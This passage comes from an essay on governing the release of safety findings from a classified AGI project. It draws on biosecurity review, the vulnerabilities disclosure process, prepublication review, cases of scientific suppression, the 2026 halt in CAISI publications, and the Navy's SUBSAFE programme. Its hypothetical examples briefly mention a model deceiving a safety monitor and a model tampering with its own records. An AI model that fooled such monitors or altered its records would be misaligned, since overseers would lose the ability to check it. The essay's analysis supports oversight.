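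The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his altered viruses spread through the air and were as harmful as the original strain, so the paper could soon enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's hybrid virus, which had not killed any ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

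In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought a better understanding of the health benefits had influenced the board. Those benefits depended partly on details that the December advice would have removed, since a surveillance team can't look for a mutation it doesn't know about. The board wanted a way to give such details only to people with a legitimate need, but no workable system existed, so members who thought health officials needed the details had little alternative to publishing them for everyone.

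The board could only advise the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary. The institutes announced on 20 April that they agreed with its recommendations. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

An AGI project could avoid some of this trouble by letting reviewers question the authors before the first decision and by setting up controlled access in advance. It could also follow the board's advice to look for such problems early in the research, before anyone writes a manuscript.

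### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies sometimes discover a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the government's procedure for deciding which to do. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision.

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) contains the current rules. The review board has representatives from ten bodies: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. White House staff direct the process. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department and uses such vulnerabilities itself, keeps the records and is supposed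 to do so neutrally.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. Objectors and experts from the submitting agency then have seven business days to reach a consensus. If they don't reach one, the board votes. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the submitting agency tells the maker within seven business days if possible. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year.

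Under the charter, board members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. To weigh the case for secrecy, they ask how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, whether agencies have another way to get the same information, and whether disclosure would expose their methods. They also consider relations with industry and other countries. The board can choose something between secrecy and disclosure, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

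Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that anyone can answer these questions reliably. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, she points out that even software makers often don't know which medical devices or banking machines contain their code.

The only published figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years, so the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome. The office doesn't know how many of the 39 were fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

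The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the board reviewed or withheld, so the public can't check officials' claim that they disclose more than 90%. The 39 disclosures could be about 90% of 43 cases or 10% of 390. The public also can't see how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them, or how many decisions change on appeal. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with more figures, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, told Zero Day that this isn't enough for proper oversight.

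Agencies can exempt flaws from the board's review if they buy them under a confidentiality agreement or receive them from a foreign government on similar terms. They report the number of exemptions to the other members. An AGI project with the same exception could prevent the release authority from reviewing a finding by promising a contractor or an ally to keep it secret.

The process also took years to work in practice. The government created it in 2010, but Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 the NSA had reviewed only its own discoveries, without the other agencies. Outsiders couldn't have noticed because the government kept the process secret until 2014.

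### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In the late 1970s, academic cryptographers began to publish work that the NSA thought could help foreign governments protect their messages. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the resulting conflict. In one case, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a letter ordering him to keep it secret, under threat of two years in prison. The letter gave no justification, end date or way to appeal. Officials withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

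The American Council on Education, a higher-education association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. None of them had sought a clearance for the work. They considered making all cryptographers submit their papers to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was necessary.

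In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and the agency would promptly return any objections, with explanations "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

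Davida, the only dissenting member, opposed any restraint. He thought reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and feared that the voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. That rate of objection is low, but cryptographers who expected an objection could have chosen not to submit their papers. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper would escape review, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also lists the agency's reviews of conference material among the causes of conflict with academics.

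Wallerstein warns that cryptography was an unusually easy case. It had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, few dangerous results and one agency that understood the subject. A classified AGI project would understand its own findings, but it would produce far more of them. Its staff would also have to submit their work, so unlike the cryptographers, they could not ignore a refusal. This makes it more important to give reasons for refusals and to allow appeals.

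### Rules that matter more than membership

The burden of proof decides close cases. The 2017 charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. Fouchier's paper passed because a majority of the 18 voters supported publication, but a rule requiring unanimity would have kept it secret. An AGI project could set the burden using the spillover score described earlier. If a finding scored below 1, anyone who wanted secrecy would have to justify it. Otherwise, supporters of release would have to show that the benefit outweighed the weeks lost.

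A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. In a 1980 grant, the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, required a cryptographer to delay publishing potentially secret results during a review. If the review took more than 60 days, the duty to wait ended. Under the vulnerabilities charter, by contrast, an agency's appeal against disclosure keeps the flaw secret until officials resolve the dispute, and the charter sets no time limit for resolving it.

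The default for missed deadlines matters even more when reviewers can't keep up. Anthropic's public dashboard of software flaws found by its models showed 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. *After the Flood* (2026), by Daniel and the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey, argues that a large influx of flaws found with AI requires changes to the vulnerabilities process. If an AGI project had a similar backlog, the default would decide about five cases in six. Automatic release would be reasonable for findings that score below 1. Riskier findings that missed the deadline could instead go to a senior official, who would have to sign any further delay.

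Reviewers should also give written reasons. The National Science Foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals but refused to accept unexplained objections. The reasons can themselves be dangerous to release, as IBM's rules for the DES tables were. The reviewer could write a full secret version for the appeal body and a short one for the scientist, such as "would save a rival computing power". Auditors could later use the secret versions to check whether the predicted harm had been real.

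Scientists need a right of appeal as well. In the vulnerabilities process, only agencies can appeal, so an employee who thinks a flaw is too dangerous to hide depends on their agency to object. The cryptographers' scheme let authors appeal, and the NSA's appointees could not outvote the others.

Finally, someone should have the job of arguing for release. Civil liberties groups complained that the vulnerabilities board had no member to represent the public. A release advocate in an AGI project would need a clearance, access to findings that nobody had submitted, and the power to appeal. The project's leaders should not control the advocate's pay or promotion, because that might discourage the advocate from objecting when it mattered.

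### What a veto costs

Suppose a project has 100 findings, 80 safe to release and 20 dangerous. A security officer and a scientist each review all of them. The officer wrongly blocks 30% of the safe findings and wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous ones. The scientist wrongly blocks 10% and wrongly clears 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

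If either reviewer can block a finding, a safe finding gets out only when both clear it, which happens 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. That releases about 50 of the 80 safe findings. A dangerous finding gets out only if both reviewers miss the danger, which happens 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time. If it takes both reviewers to block a finding, only 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the safe findings are withheld, but 24% of the dangerous ones get out.

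| Rule | Safe findings wrongly withheld | Dangerous findings wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| The officer decides alone | 24 | 1 |
| The scientist decides alone | 8 | 4 |
| Either can block | 29.6 | 0.2 |
| Both must block | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 7.8 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the third reviewer wrongly blocks 20% of the safe findings and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. This reviewer would see only about 32 of the 100 findings, yet the process would block fewer safe findings and clear fewer dangerous ones than if either of the first two reviewers decided alone.

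The best rule depends on how much more harmful a wrongful release is than a wrongful withholding. If a wrongful release is between about 1.3 and 47 times as harmful, the third reviewer is the best choice. Above that range, either reviewer should be able to block a release alone, and below it, blocking should require both. In the earlier break-even example, the two errors were about equally harmful. Withholding the method that lost 3 weeks gave up a net 2.5 points of risk reduction, while releasing the one that lost 12 weeks added a net 2 points of risk. That comparison favours requiring both reviewers to block, but a release is irreversible, which is a reason to give wrongful releases more weight.

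Giving many agencies a veto can block most of the safe findings. If any one of ten agencies could stop a release, and each independently and wrongly blocked 20% of the safe findings, only about 9 of the 80 safe findings would be released.

Extra reviewers also help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the officer wrongly blocks every safe finding that the scientist does, and the scientist misses every danger that the officer misses. The officer then blocks everything the scientist blocks, so letting either block gives the same result as the officer deciding alone, and requiring both to block gives the same result as the scientist deciding alone. If a project chose two reviewers from the same agency, with the same training and the same fear of blame, the second could end up repeating the first one's judgment.

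## Reviewing scientists' papers before publication

Scientists' papers would probably make up most of what a release authority judges. Each one would go through prepublication review, which US courts have upheld even for writing that contains no secrets. Reviewers are supposed to remove dangerous details and leave the rest. But several agencies have been accused of using review, or ordinary management powers, against findings that embarrassed them.

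### From signature to publication

US officials and contractors who want a clearance sign Standard Form 312, promising not to disclose classified information without authorisation. Those who work with compartmented intelligence also sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit anything they write about it for review before showing it to anyone without the right access. That duty continues after they leave. An AGI project would probably need an agreement like Form 4414, because its scientists could reveal a secret without recognising it.

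Suppose a researcher finds a trick that lets a model deceive a widely used monitor. She submits the complete draft to the review office before sending it to any journal. A reviewer checks each statement against the classification guide and sends any passages that might contain other agencies' information to those agencies. Under Form 4414, she is promised an answer within 30 working days. Under the sample guide described earlier, the reviewer would delete the description of the trick and keep the finding that the monitor fails.

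The researcher could then propose vaguer wording or show that the government had already published the deleted facts. If that failed, she could appeal within the agency and then go to court. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court said it would defer to the CIA's judgement of harm only if the agency explained with reasonable specificity why each deleted item was secret.

Current employees often need a second approval, called policy clearance, in which a manager or press officer checks whether the paper is accurate and consistent with the agency's positions. Policy clearance does not concern secrecy, but if the same office also does the security review, the author may never learn which review delayed her paper.

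### What the courts allow

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval* in 1977, which criticised the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon. He had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review but didn't do so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information.

The government argued that Snepp had no right to make that judgement himself. A former officer may not realise that a harmless-looking detail identifies a source, and foreign agents may stop cooperating if they think officers can publish what they like. Snepp replied that the agreement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and that punishing him for an unclassified book protected no secret. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government without hearing oral argument. Snepp had to surrender his earnings from the book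 and submit his future writing about the agency for review.

Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that an agency could misuse review to delay a critical work, or to press its author to make changes that secrecy didn't require. Five former officials made that danger central to *Edgar v. Haines*, their lawsuit against the CIA, the NSA, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for clearance to publish a book about the abuse of prisoners.

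The five plaintiffs argued that the agencies' rules covered too much writing, used vague standards and set no binding deadlines, which left reviewers free to favour friendly authors. They wanted the court to apply a stricter test than the one in Snepp's case. The agencies answered that employees had accepted review in return for access to secrets, and that authors could still challenge particular deletions. In June 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled for the agencies, holding that Snepp's case required only reasonable restrictions and that these were reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2022.

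A classified AGI project could therefore expect courts to uphold its review system even if it were slow. Scientists would depend mainly on the project's own rules for protection. Journal papers usually earn no money, so the threat of losing the earnings would not deter many scientists from skipping review, but losing a clearance could end a career.

### Radiation, climate and disarmament

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the Atomic Energy Commission funded. The commission also promoted nuclear power. In 1969 Tamplin wrote a rebuttal to a claim that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. He estimated the number at about 4,000. Commission officials liked the rebuttal but urged him to leave out his estimate, which they thought belonged in a separate technical paper.

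That October, Gofman and Tamplin estimated that radiation would cause 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed. They later doubled the estimate and called for cutting the limit to a tenth. The commission replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than the limit, and that the two men had extrapolated too freely from high doses.

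According to Gofman, laboratory managers then deleted most of a talk Tamplin planned to give in December, and relented only after Gofman threatened to expose them. Tamplin also lost nearly all of his dozen or so staff. The commission denied any reprisal, and the laboratory attributed the staff cuts to budgets and priorities. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and judged the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was probably too high, but their main recommendation had merit.

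The evidence is better for James Hansen, who directed NASA's climate institute in New York. After he called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in a lecture in December 2005, NASA's press office told him that it would review his lectures, papers and interview requests. It also turned down National Public Radio's request to interview him. Hansen told the *New York Times*, which published the story in January 2006.

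NASA's inspector general reported in June 2008 that the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in the material it released to the public between autumn 2004 and early 2006. The interference happened during policy clearance and did not require anyone to call the science secret. Senior press officials said they had delayed news releases because there were too many and the drafts were poor, but the inspector general found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive. The report found no credible evidence that higher-ranking officials had ordered the interference, or that NASA had stopped its scientists from publishing in journals.

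In the third case, officials did invoke secrecy. James Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote an article in his own time that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. A laboratory reviewer cleared it as unclassified, and the journal *Survival* published it in February 2013. Days later, after congressional staff asked about the article, laboratory officials told Doyle that it contained classified information. They inspected his home computer and docked his pay, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. The laboratory laid him off in July 2014.

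According to the official account, the article had been classified all along and the first reviewer had missed this. The Energy Department upheld that view, and the laboratory said the layoff was part of a wider staff reduction. Both claims could be true, but outsiders can't check whether the article was classified, because identifying the secret passage would confirm the secret.

### The halt at the US testing centre

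The most recent case is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). From 2025, its duties included leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It published several evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported security weaknesses and censorship in Chinese models, and in April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

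On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models to test before release. A week later, the web page with the announcement was gone, and officials did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

The halt came in June, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified benchmark. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The main source is a Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people also said the White House had ordered the May announcement removed.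 The centre continued to test models internally.

The reported reason for the halt was security. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security after companies had built models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could carry out cyberattacks. This is a plausible reason to withhold some results, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose a tool. But the story includes no example of a CAISI report that did harm. According to the story, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing.

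Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, soon objected. In a letter of 30 June, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American AI but asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

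Despite the halt, the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The paper gives the American models' results as group averages and does not name the models.

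Defenders needed a quick warning because Moonshot was about to release the model's weights, which could explain this exception. But the result also made American companies look good, and a government that wanted to publish only good news might have made the same choice. British officials had planned to test Kimi K3 anyway, so the result might have become public even if the Americans had withheld it.

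Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to publish them "as appropriate" (Khanna, 2026). The July assessment covered only cyber capabilities. It was also preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run, so the lack of propaganda and censorship findings doesn't prove that anyone removed them. Khanna asked the secretary to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for blocking the reports.

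In October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale published the general results but kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. The centre could presumably have done the same with its own tests.

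The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre was still not publishing its research in early November. It had no permanent director, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. In an earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

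Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre could use both, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre's tests had little effect on the government's decisions about new models even before the autumn.

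No public document shows who gave the June instruction, which subjects it covered or when it was supposed to end, and there is no public evidence that anyone changed a finding. But the reported reason suggests an end date, because the order's 60-day deadline for the classified process passed on 1 August. The White House met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, according to reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but did not say what the framework contained. Three months later, the centre was still silent. Officials may have meant "implementation" more broadly, but the June explanation needed updating by autumn.

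The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evaluations before and during the American halt. In one from before the halt, Digital Today reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of the hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, but no model managed a simulated attack on industrial controls. In July, during the halt, UK AISI published cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These results are weaker evidence of a difference between Britain and the United States, because the American centre also helped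 to publish a cyber assessment of a Chinese model that month.

The GPT-5.5 evaluation publicly reported how well two named American models could hack. Both were commercial products, but a secret project would have more to lose by publishing such scores.

Closeness to the intelligence services doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Transformer reports that the British institute's interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Money may explain some of it, because the institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Britain also has less of a lead to protect. Outsiders can see only what the institute chose to release, so they can't tell how many evaluations it withheld.

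### Signs of suppression

An inspector with access to a project's records could start by looking at delays. Suppose reviewers miss the deadline for 3 of 20 papers that report a safety method working and 11 of 20 that report one failing. If the results made no difference to the reviewers, papers about failures would be delayed this disproportionately, or more so, only about 1% of the time by chance. But papers about failures may contain more dangerous detail, such as how to defeat a monitor, so the inspector should compare papers with similar spillover scores before suspecting anyone.

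The edits are more revealing. Suppose a draft reads, "The monitor missed 40% of deceptive answers when the model used this trick," and then explains the trick. A security reviewer might remove the explanation, and perhaps the percentage. If the published paper reads, "The monitor performed well in most trials," someone has changed the conclusion, which no classification guide could require. The commission's advice to Tamplin was a milder version of this, because following it would have put the reassuring half of his work in one paper and the worrying half in another.

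Classifying a paper after publication deserves an immediate inquiry, since it can rarely make the information secret again. An inspector would ask who requested the second review, what prompted it, and whether the rule cited for classifying the paper existed when the first reviewer cleared it. In Doyle's case, the interest from Congress would be an obvious place to start.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What an inspector could check | Main defence |
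|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news takes longer to clear | It contains more dangerous detail | Review times for papers with similar spillover scores | A deadline for the whole process |
| Edits change conclusions | The draft overstated its results | The submitted and published versions | Separate security review and policy clearance |
| Officials classify a published paper | The first reviewer made a mistake | Who asked for the second look, and why | Written reasons and an appeal |
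| A whole subject disappears | Staff moved to other work | The list of tests run against the list of reports | A written reason and end date for any general halt |
| An author loses staff or a job | The budget shrank | Whether similar teams lost as much | An appeal outside the author's management |

Outsiders can see less, though they can notice when a subject disappears, as Khanna did, or when a regular series stops. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes another series that ended this year, which Congress had used to help decide which weapons to fund. A project could help by printing submission and clearance dates on every paper. It would also have to publish how many papers were still waiting and for how long, because the worst delays affect papers that never appear.

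### Defences

A deadline should cover policy clearance and referrals to other agencies as well as security review. Otherwise, an official who wants to delay a paper can send it for a review that has no deadline.

Each deletion should cite a row in the classification guide. If no row fits, either the guide has a gap, which its authors can fix, or the reviewer had some other motive. The same rule should apply to general halts like the one in June, when a single instruction replaced many separate decisions and nobody had to justify withholding a particular report.

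Separating the two kinds of approval means giving each office different powers. Security reviewers could delete protected facts but not rewrite sentences. Policy officials could send comments or require a note that the views are the author's own, but could not delete anything. NASA adopted part of this idea in March 2006, when new rules let its scientists give reporters their personal views if they labelled them as personal. This separation would not have protected Hansen's news releases, since a press office can always decline to issue one.

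Authors also need to be able to appeal against retaliation. Tamplin complained partly about losing staff and Doyle about losing his job, and an appeal body that could only restore deleted sentences would have helped neither of them. The body would need the power to examine budgets, access and dismissals in the months after a scientist submitted an unwelcome paper.

None of these defences helps if leaders stop scientists from writing up a finding. A project could log every safety test when the test begins, along with its purpose and expected finish date, and give the inspector the log. The inspector could then ask for the results of any test that never led to a paper.

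## Publishing incident lessons and operating practice without designs

Much of what a classified AGI project learned about safety would never appear in a scientific paper. After an accident, the most useful lesson may be a rule about who checks a piece of work and what evidence they need. The US Navy has shared such rules with outsiders for decades while keeping its submarine designs secret. AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their accidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

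### The loss of the Thresher

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off Cape Cod. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, records that the Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could dive.

A court of inquiry and congressional hearings concluded that a seawater pipe had most probably failed and flooded the engine room of USS Thresher (Eccles, 2008, *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher*). Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, told Congress that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, as many as they could without delaying the ship, and found 14% substandard.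 At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been substandard. The Navy believes that spray from a failed joint shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

Bruce Rule, who analysed underwater sound recordings for the Navy, has argued that an electrical failure came first and that major flooding began only when the hull collapsed. For decades, outsiders could not check either account properly because the Navy kept most of the inquiry's record secret. It began releasing the documents in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued.

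### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in June 1963 and issued the certification rules that December. The programme aims for "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover from a flood. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE first sets a boundary around the structures, systems and components that keep water out or help the crew recover from flooding. The boundary includes a seawater valve but not a galley oven. Everything inside it needs strict control of materials, work and records, which would be too expensive to apply to the whole submarine.

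Each item inside the boundary also needs "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about its quality that someone else can verify from observations, measurements or tests. For a welded pipe, the evidence might include a test of the metal, the welder's qualifications and a signed inspection. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however well someone did it.

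Three groups share authority over the work. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, an independent technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety and quality office checks compliance. If a shipyard replaced a submarine's seawater valve and then lost the record of the new valve's alloy, the manager could not waive the requirement to keep the submarine on schedule. The technical authority would have to decide whether to test the metal, limit the diving depth or reject the valve.

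The Navy also carries out two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines the evidence for one submarine before its sea trials. A functional audit, usually done once a year, examines how a shipyard or contractor works and can find poor practices before they lead to a defective submarine.

### What the loss record can prove

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, though it lost the uncertified USS Scorpion in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said the evidence indicated SUBSAFE would not have prevented that loss, but investigators never established the cause with certainty.

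At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines since 1963, so chance can't explain the improvement. SUBSAFE's share of the improvement is harder to determine. The last two losses before the Thresher followed a battery fire and a collision, neither of which the programme addresses. Submarines and training also changed a great deal after 1963.

Comparison with another navy doesn't settle the question either. The Soviet Union and Russia lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000, which shows that losses were hard to avoid. But those four disasters began with fires or explosions, so the comparison is stronger evidence for American submarine safety as a whole than for SUBSAFE in particular. The USS San Francisco provides more direct evidence. It hit an undersea mountain in 2005 and still surfaced, although one sailor died.

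A record with no losses also leaves the true risk somewhat uncertain. As a rough guess, certified submarines have served for 5,000 submarine-years. By a common statistical rule, their true loss rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000 submarine-years, or one loss every 24 years for a fleet of 70. That would be much better than the record before 1963. By the same rule, an AGI project that had run for two years without a serious incident could not rule out an average of 1.5 serious incidents a year.

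### How the lessons reached outsiders

In August 2002, NASA and the Navy formed a team to compare their safety methods. NASA (2003) says this Benchmarking Exchange focused on "policies, processes, accountability, and control measures". NASA staff studied SUBSAFE and then Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal.

NASA (2002) published the findings on SUBSAFE on 20 December. Six weeks later, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. By then, NASA had a good description of the Navy's methods but had not had time to adopt them.

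The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, used SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models for managing dangerous technology. It found that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, technical requirements and waivers, and had issued more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The board recommended that an independent authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule control the requirements and waivers. This arrangement is much like SUBSAFE's separation of powers, and NASA could copy it without knowing how the submarines worked.

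The secret programme also used lessons from outside. The board noted that Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the 1986 Challenger disaster, which NASA had investigated in public.

Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded Naval Reactors, explained its methods to Congress in May 1979, two months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He described technically competent managers, personal responsibility, demanding training, conservative design and prompt reporting of problems. He also warned that the programme had no single gimmick for others to copy, because each part depended on the rest. One of his successors was similarly careful not to prescribe a solution for NASA in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, U.S. Navy* (Bowman, 2003).

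Given Rickover's warning, exporting practices one at a time is risky. A company could copy SUBSAFE's paperwork but let the programme manager overrule the inspectors, in which case the paperwork would not protect anyone. People who have worked in the whole system can help prevent this. When American nuclear companies set up an institute in December 1979 to inspect plants and spread lessons from incidents, they chose Dennis Wilkinson, the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, to run it.

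Naval Reactors still publishes results as well as methods. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers workers' radiation doses, and *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) covers workplace safety and health. The programme's staff prepared both reports and its director approved them, so readers have to consider what an insider might leave out.

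### Shippingport

Naval Reactors released much more about Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania whose design Rickover's organisation directed. The station reached full power in December 1957 and was the first large American nuclear plant built only to generate electricity. Its reactor was developed from a cancelled design for an aircraft carrier reactor.

Engineers published detailed reports on the plant and, in 1958, a technical book. Readers could learn how to control the reactor and contain an accident, but also how to build the reactor and its fuel. Other companies adopted much of this technology, including uranium oxide pellets in zirconium alloy tubes. Most of the world's power reactors now use the same basic pressurised-water system.

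The US government wanted a civilian nuclear industry, so it intended the equivalent of capability spillover. It could still protect what mattered most to the Navy, a compact, quiet reactor that runs for years without refuelling, because power stations don't need one. An AGI project could try something similar by releasing an older model with everything it knew about making that model safe. But a general-purpose AI system doesn't divide as neatly into civilian and military versions, and rivals might apply the same safety methods to a stronger model.

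### Why practice travels more easily than technical fixes

If the Navy had shared a stronger pipe joint with outsiders instead of a management method, it would have needed to give the joint's alloy, size and pressure rating for the description to be useful. Sea pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 metres, so a joint rated for 40 atmospheres suggests that the submarine can dive to about 400 metres. Outsiders can't infer the depth from a rule that every joint needs a signed inspection record.

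A technical fix also fits a particular design. NASA had no use for a submarine's pipe joints, but a rival navy with similar submarines might have found them very useful. So the people who can benefit most from a fix are often the ones who can learn most from it about the original system. Operating practice avoids much of this problem because a space agency and a shipyard can use the same rule.

A safety practice can also be useful even if it was based on a mistake about what caused an accident. If Rule is right that the Thresher's trouble began with an electrical failure, better pipe joints alone would not have saved it. But SUBSAFE also covers the systems a crew needs to recover, so it would still have addressed part of the problem.

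Any laboratory could adopt an AGI project's rule that someone outside the test team must close every alert. Publishing a technical fix, such as a change in training that stops a model from tampering with its records, might reveal how the project trains its models. But some technical advice is general enough to release, such as storing records where a model can't alter them.

SUBSAFE's methods would suit an AGI project's containment systems better than its models. The project could draw a certification boundary around the network barriers, records, alarms and shutdown controls that contain a model, and require objective evidence that each one works. No existing test provides equally strong evidence that a model is aligned, so certifying the containment should not imply that the model is safe.

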